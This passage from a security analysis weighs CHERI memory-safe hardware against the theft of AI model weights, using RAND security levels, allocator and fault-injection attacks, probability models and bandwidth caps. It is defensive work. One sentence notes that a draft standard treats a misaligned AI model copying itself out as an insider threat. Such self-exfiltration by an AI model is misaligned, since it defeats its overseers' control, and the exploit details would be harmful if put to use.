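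Revocation would not have prevented this, because CHERI systems revoke capabilities only to heap memory. Stack memory is reused too often for quarantine and sweeps to be practical. Watson and colleagues say that bugs of this type are more frequent in C++ than in C and that no obvious compiler technique addresses them. PyTorch is mostly C++ beneath its Python interface, so the limitation probably applies to it.

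CHERI also permits *type confusion*, in which a program treats one kind of object as another. The hardware can distinguish a pointer from a number, but it can't check whether a pointer leads to the right kind of object. Joly and Amar expect such bugs to remain exploitable, though with much more effort than on a conventional processor. Since then, their group's work has led CHERI's developers to seal all the pointers that direct a program's control flow, and CheriBSD further tightened the bounds on executable capabilities in July 2026.

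### Mistakes in the memory allocator

How well bounds protect heap memory depends on the allocator that sets them. In one of Joly and Amar's examples, JavaScriptCore's own allocator had not yet been adapted and gave objects bounds of 16 KB, so an out-of-bounds read worked on CHERI as it did on an ordinary computer. The developers have since fixed this in a development branch.

In *Picking a CHERI Allocator*, Bramley, Jacob and colleagues (2023) looked for subtler errors by running five simple attacks against the allocators available for CheriBSD. Only snmalloc resisted all five. Three succeeded against the default allocator, a modified version of jemalloc.

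Most of the trouble comes from `realloc`, which resizes a block of memory. No program can widen a capability, so when `realloc` enlarges a block in place, it must derive the new capability from a wider one that the allocator keeps for itself. Suppose the example server stores its 32-byte data key in a 256-byte buffer, shrinks the buffer to one byte and passes it to an untrusted compartment. If the compartment calls `realloc` to enlarge the buffer to 256 bytes again, it may get a capability to the same memory with the key still in it.

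The default allocator had two related flaws. Code that held a capability without write permission could pass it to `realloc` and receive a writable one. Code could also free a shrunken block, request a larger one and find the old contents in it.

Bramley and colleagues suggest simple remedies for the first two flaws. The allocator should clear any part of a block that it takes back, and it should never return more permissions than the caller already had. The third has no general remedy, but clearing memory when a program frees it helps, and revocation can remove leftover capabilities to the block.

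For all three attacks, the attacker must be able to call the allocator, so they matter most where an operator relies on compartments inside one process. An ordinary overflow in a file parser would not give an outsider this ability.

CheriBSD has changed its heap software since 2023. The CheriBSD 25.03 release made revocation faster and more stable, and CHERI Alliance's *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD* describes a plan to build revocation into the allocator. In a June 2025 message on a FreeBSD mailing list, a developer said that CheriBSD had returned to jemalloc with a wrapper for revocation, and named snmalloc as a longer-term candidate. No public source seems to confirm that the default allocator now resists all three attacks, but an operator could rerun the tests, which are public.

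### Faults in the hardware

CHERI's guarantees also assume that the processor and memory work correctly. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) examined what happens when an attacker can cause precise errors. Schreyer modified an emulator of a pure-capability RISC-V system to flip chosen bits in a capability's tag or bounds, or to skip the check on a store instruction.

Four kinds of attack then succeeded with only one or two faults each: buffer overflow, control-flow hijacking, corruption of ordinary data, and use of freed memory. For example, one flipped bit in a capability's bounds could allow a buffer overflow.

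These numbers are lower bounds, because an emulator can place each fault exactly where the attacker wants it. On a real machine, the attacker would have to hit the right bit at the right moment. Physical attacks are outside CHERI's stated threat model, but software can also cause some faults. *Rowhammer*, for example, flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

Schreyer recommends error-correcting memory for capabilities, among other measures. Servers generally have such memory, but it doesn't automatically cover the tags, so the designer of a CHERI server would have to make sure that it does. According to Watson and colleagues, Morello can store its tags in memory bits that normally serve error correction.

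Without CHERI, an attacker could have exploited the same software bugs without inducing any faults, so the thesis does not suggest that CHERI makes fault attacks easier.

### Attackers who already have valid access

No configuration does much against an attacker who uses the system as designed. Somebody with a stolen administrator password can log in and copy the weights, or ask the key service to decrypt them. A malicious employee who is allowed to deploy code to the server can add a line that sends the weights elsewhere. Separate approvals, limits on outgoing traffic and confidential computing are more relevant to these attacks than capabilities on the CPU.

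Compromised dependencies are a similar problem. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to Python's public package index, and people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds for Linux received it instead of the real one. It collected files from their machines and sent them out. Such an attack doesn't require a memory bug, because users install and run the package themselves.

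Library compartments could restrict a malicious native library if their developers fix the leaks between compartments. They would help less against a malicious package written in Python, because the interpreter lets one module read another's objects.

Side channels also remain open, so the weights can still leak through timing or shared caches. But leaked addresses don't help an attacker forge a capability, because CHERI's checks don't rely on any secret. This is an advantage over some other defences, such as Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which gives each piece of memory one of 16 "colours" and checks that a pointer's colour matches. Microsoft points out that an attacker who learns a colour through a side channel can construct a pointer that passes the check.

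## How much does partial adoption help against a state-level attacker?

Most of the attackers considered so far had one bug to exploit. A state that badly wants a model's weights probably has many, and it can also bribe people or tamper with equipment. RAND (2024) sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each to a security level, SL1 to SL5. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups, which can run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, and an SL5 system could plausibly stop most of these.

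In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues assume a state-level attacker whose effort is comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public research. The state also has infrastructure and access built up over decades. Its methods include insiders, supply chains, physical intrusion, network attacks and side channels. The draft also treats a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves specific defences to later versions.

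CHERI on the host addresses only a small part of the threat from a state-level attacker. RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights. By a rough count, six rely mainly on software flaws of the kind that pure-capability code might block: the four ways of running unauthorised code, code flaws in access-control systems, and existing flaws in machine learning software. A few others, such as gaining extra privileges, sometimes involve memory bugs. Most of the rest, from extortion to targeting less secure copies of the weights, don't involve such flaws. The count understates CHERI's relevance, because attackers exploit software flaws far more often than they break into buildings. But RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

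### An illustrative model of routes and stages

The probabilities below are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

Suppose an attacker has five independent routes to the weights: a memory bug in the code that handles uploads, one in the kernel, one in the GPU runtime, a stolen administrator password and a bribed employee. Each route succeeds with probability 0.2. The theft fails only if all five routes fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.67.

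Suppose that converting a component cuts its route's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.06. If the operator converts the three software components, theft still succeeds with probability 1 − 0.94<sup>3</sup> × 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 0.47. Even a perfect conversion of all three would leave a probability of 0.36, because the password and employee routes would remain open. Cutting all five routes to 0.06 would leave 0.27, but the operator would need something other than CHERI for the password and the employee.

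The first conversion helps least because the other routes are still open to the attacker. It lowers the attacker's chance of success by 0.06, from 0.67 to 0.61, whereas closing the fifth route after the other four lowers it by 0.11.

Stages behave differently. Suppose the attacker has to take over a process on the host and then break out of it through the kernel, and each stage succeeds with probability 0.5. Theft then succeeds with probability 0.25. If converting one stage cuts it to 0.15, the total falls to 0.075. One conversion has reduced the attacker's chance by 70%, while three conversions on parallel routes reduced it by only 30%. **Conversion therefore pays most where every route to the weights has to pass.**

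### Testing the assumptions

RAND says that distinct kinds of attack can often act as independent routes to the weights, but a skilled team is probably good at several of them. Suppose half of all attackers succeed on each route with probability 0.35 and the other half with probability 0.05, so the average is still 0.2. The chance of theft then falls from 0.56 to 0.42 when the operator converts three components. This improvement is slightly smaller than before, but the conclusion is the same.

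Dependence between stages does more harm. Suppose the attacker has a 0.2 chance of having a single flaw that defeats both stages, perhaps in a legacy driver with access to all of kernel memory. If each stage still fails half the time overall, theft succeeds with probability 0.31. Converting one stage lowers this only to 0.23, because the shared flaw defeats the converted stage too.

| Case | Before conversion | After conversion |
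|---|---|---|
| Five routes, three converted | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| The same, with attackers of unequal skill | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Two stages, one converted | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| The same, with a flaw that defeats both | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Two stages, one converted, ten independent attempts | 0.94 | 0.54 |

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryptors, one behind the other, on every link between facilities. The encryptors must come from different suppliers, which makes them less likely to share a flaw. RAND's SL5 benchmark specifies eight independent layers of security. If an attacker had a 0.5 probability of passing each layer, they would pass all eight once in 256 attempts on average. An operator who recompiled the software in several layers for the same CHERI processor could not count those layers as fully independent, since one flaw in the chip or the compiler might weaken them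 all.

The last row of the table accounts for repeated attempts, since a state can keep trying for years. After ten independent attempts, even the converted system is more likely than not to have lost its weights.

The assumed 70% cut is also generous. It resembles Microsoft's estimate that CHERI and its companion mitigations would have blocked about 67% of one year's memory-safety vulnerabilities, but that is a share of bugs, and an attacker needs only one that works. If an attacker has five bugs in a component, and each independently has a 67% chance of being useless after conversion, at least one will still work 86% of the time. RAND expects the most capable states to have many *zero-days*, flaws that the vendor does not yet know about.

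### Attackers can move to the legacy code

The main objection to partial adoption is that a capable attacker will look for the components the operator didn't convert. On a machine learning host, these probably include the vendor's GPU runtime, which handles plaintext weights. Bounds checks in the parser don't stop an attacker who exploits a bug in that runtime.

AI makes such bugs easier to find. A language model found the FreeBSD kernel flaw described earlier, which could let a remote attacker run code.

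Public records probably understate how many flaws attackers use. According to a public database that RAND cites, attackers exploited at least 186 of the vulnerabilities discovered in 2022, including 47 that were of high or very high value to them. That count includes only exploitation that somebody noticed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

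Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws. But Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that attackers may benefit sooner, because defenders have to evaluate new tools, get approval and coordinate before they deploy anything. With a closed GPU runtime, the operator also has to wait for the vendor's patch.

Faster bug discovery also strengthens the case for conversion, because a bounds check stops an overflow even if attackers find the bug before defenders do. CheriBSD, for example, stopped the FreeBSD overflow without a patch. AI could do much of the porting work, at least where the source code is available. The gap between converted and legacy code on the same host would then matter more, because attackers would find the flaws in the legacy code sooner.

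### What partial protection still makes harder

Converting one program can break an *exploit chain*, a sequence of bugs in which each gives access to the next. For example, an attacker may need a parser bug to reach a kernel bug.

Partial adoption raises the price of an attack, but that alone won't stop an SL5 attacker. RAND gives $500,000 as an example estimate for a bug that lets an attacker run code remotely in Chrome. If partial adoption made a similar exploit ten times as expensive, it would cost $5 million, or 0.5% of a $1 billion budget. The increase matters more to an OC4 group that has to divide its money and its best people among over 100 operations a year.

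A state also saves money by using the same exploit against many targets, so each attack can cost far less than developing the exploit. Reuse would help less against a CHERI host. Exploits that work on ordinary servers would often fail against its converted code, and replacements might be of little use elsewhere because few other targets use CHERI. The host loses this protection wherever the attacker can reach legacy code, because existing exploits would probably still work there.

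CHERI also makes failed attacks visible. An overflow that misses its target may silently corrupt data on a conventional machine, but on a CHERI machine it stops the program at a known instruction, and the operator can investigate.

A state can reduce the risk that a fault exposes its attack by buying the same hardware and rehearsing until the exploit causes no faults. It can't rehearse everything, because it may not know the real server's exact software versions or memory layout. But an attack that goes through a legacy library's full-range DDC, or one that only changes ordinary data, may never cause a fault. The operator also needs staff who treat an unexplained bounds fault as a possible attack instead of just restarting the server.

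Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 systems to protect availability as well as secrecy, so an attacker who can crash a server at will still undermines one of those goals. For weight theft, secrecy takes priority over availability under RAND's benchmark.

### Safer languages and verified isolation

An operator could spend the same effort on other defences, several of which already work on hardware that anyone can buy.

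One option is to rewrite the parsers in a memory-safe language such as Rust. Moore (2025), in *About CHERI*, calls Rust great for new code but suggests it may be impractical for the vast body of existing code. That is a good argument for CHERI in a kernel or a large framework, but a weaker one for a parser, which is often small enough to rewrite and test in full. Nevo wants the US defence research agency DARPA to build on TRACTOR, its programme for translating C into Rust, which could further strengthen the case for rewriting. Moore points out that CHERI would still be useful for the parts of a Rust program that the compiler can't check.

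Another option is to prove that the software separating two parts of a system is correct. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has done this for part of its hypervisor. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a small component, written in Rust, that controls all access to the memory, processor registers and devices of virtual machines. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through this component and cannot reach customers' data directly. AWS proved four things about it:

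- No unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified call to the component behaves as its specification requires.
- The code never encounters a runtime error.
- The code contains no memory-safety violations, such as buffer overflows.

The proofs so far cover the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. They assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. InfoQ (2026) dates the general release to June 2026, on servers with AWS's own Graviton5 processors.

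A proof of isolation gives stronger evidence for the boundary between virtual machines than a pure-capability hypervisor could. Recompiling a hypervisor for CHERI blocks many memory bugs but leaves logic errors, such as a mapping that gives one customer access to another's memory page. A proof rules out both, within its assumptions, but it doesn't protect the model weights from a GPU runtime inside the same virtual machine.

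Verification and CHERI can complement each other. The verified microkernel seL4 isolates programs in separate address spaces, but not components within the same address space. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI-seL4 and CHERI-Microkit released* describes a research prototype that adds CHERI's protection to seL4.

People disagree about how far verification can scale. On the seL4 mailing list, one contributor called it impractical for large C and C++ systems that change daily, such as Linux and FreeBSD. Another called that a "somewhat courageous statement" and pointed to work on making verification more repeatable. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project that aims to settle part of the question by using AI to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel, which set up connections for the WireGuard encrypted network protocol. This is a serious test, but it covers a tiny fraction of the kernel. For most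 of the software on a host, recompilation is likely to remain less work than verification for some time.

### Limits on what can leave

Weights are unusually large for secrets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and an attacker who can read all of them still has to get them out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls weights "uniquely defensible" partly because of their size.

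Thiergart and colleagues use this in their design. They put every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights into a *Weight Enclave*, an isolated network within a single facility, and require hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap holds even if nobody detects the attack. The draft leaves the exact rate open because it depends on the size of the model and the threat.

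Sending one terabyte (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) at 1 Mbit/s takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The table compares this with sending a 32-byte data key.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 TB of weights | Time to send the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 0.0003 milliseconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 26 milliseconds |

A slow theft also gives the operator time to notice it. If they had a 1% chance of noticing it on any given day, they would have a 61% chance of noticing within 93 days.

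The limit must leave room for legitimate output. At 17 bits per token, 1 Mbit/s carries about 59 answers per second, each 1,000 tokens long. This might be plenty for a research group but far too little for a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate use.

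Attackers could also cut the transfer from 93 days to about 23 by taking a copy of the weights at a quarter of the precision. A network cap wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive. IAPS mentions management networks and covert channels as other ways out, so the operator has to cap or close those too.

A bandwidth limit protects large secrets such as model weights, but not a key, which is small enough to get through almost instantly. An attacker who already has a copy of the encrypted weights needs only that key. CHERI can protect the key well if a small pure-capability program handles it, but it can't keep the weights from a GPU runtime that has to read them.

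RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a design for facilities that run trained models at SL5. The design strictly divides the system into parts, connects them through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and uses formal methods to verify the protocols between them. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but now thinks operators could build such facilities with proven technology.

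The facilities would be less flexible, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would also suit CHERI, since the operator could convert it once instead of repeating the work for frequent releases. But the facilities could be built before a CHERI server processor is available.

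### What the SL5 documents say about CHERI

CHERI does not appear in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the seven chapters of RAND's 2024 report, Nevo's later essay, or RAND's summary of its 2026 design. The closest item in the 2024 report is "CPU anti-exploitation features", which RAND lists as a basic measure for SL1.

This omission doesn't show that anyone evaluated CHERI and rejected it. The SL5 draft covers only measures that organisations must plan years ahead. A CHERI server processor seems to qualify, but the draft's hardware requirements concentrate on accelerators that block access from the host, which makes the host's memory safety less important. The UK government, by contrast, reports more than £80 million of public funding for CHERI and £200 million of industry investment.

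At the most critical points, RAND's approach to SL4 requires the hardware itself to enforce the key assumptions and no longer relies on software assurances or general-purpose hardware. Any use of CHERI would meet this requirement only partly, because CHERI enforces bounds in hardware but software decides which capabilities each component receives.

A new processor also brings its own risks. Faily notes that hardware supply chains are as open to attack as software ones. If only one company made CHERI server chips, the operator would have no other supplier.

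### A reasonable order of conversion

Neumann and Watson (2010) designed CHERI to be adopted gradually, with a focus on hypervisors, kernels and language runtimes. An operator who fears a state-level attacker has reason to start with an even smaller set of software.

Some work should come before any conversion. The operator can cap outbound bandwidth, choose accelerators that deny access to the host where these exist, and remove software that the host doesn't need. Deleting a monitoring agent is cheaper than porting it and also removes its logic errors. If CHERI servers then became available, the following order would make sense:

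1. **The key service and its clients.** Anyone who wants to decrypt stolen files needs the key, and bandwidth limits can't protect it. These small programs also don't have to wait for a GPU vendor.
2. **The software at the enclave's exit.** All network traffic out of the enclave passes through it, which makes it a stage that many routes share. The hardware cap should stay in place in case this software fails.
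3. **The firmware, hypervisor, kernel and GPU driver, as one project.** A state may already be able to run code on the host, so the layers with authority over the weights come before the applications. Converting the kernel around a legacy driver would leave a shared flaw of the kind that spoiled the two-stage model. If verified isolation is available for the hypervisor, the operator could use that and convert the rest.
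4. **The programs that load the weights and parse untrusted files.** The operator should first move the parsers and the GPU runtime into separate processes. Parsers that are easy to rewrite in Rust don't have to wait for CHERI.
5. **The Python interpreter and machine learning framework.** They contain a lot of vulnerable code, but they are large, change often and may have to match the GPU runtime if they share its process.
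6. **The GPU runtime.** It would deserve a much higher place if the operator could convert it alone. With a closed runtime, only the vendor can, so the operator should ask for a pure-capability version early and plan on not getting one.

An operator who mainly fears criminals should take the fourth step first. Criminals are more likely to attack through a malicious upload, and fewer of them will have a kernel exploit or an insider.
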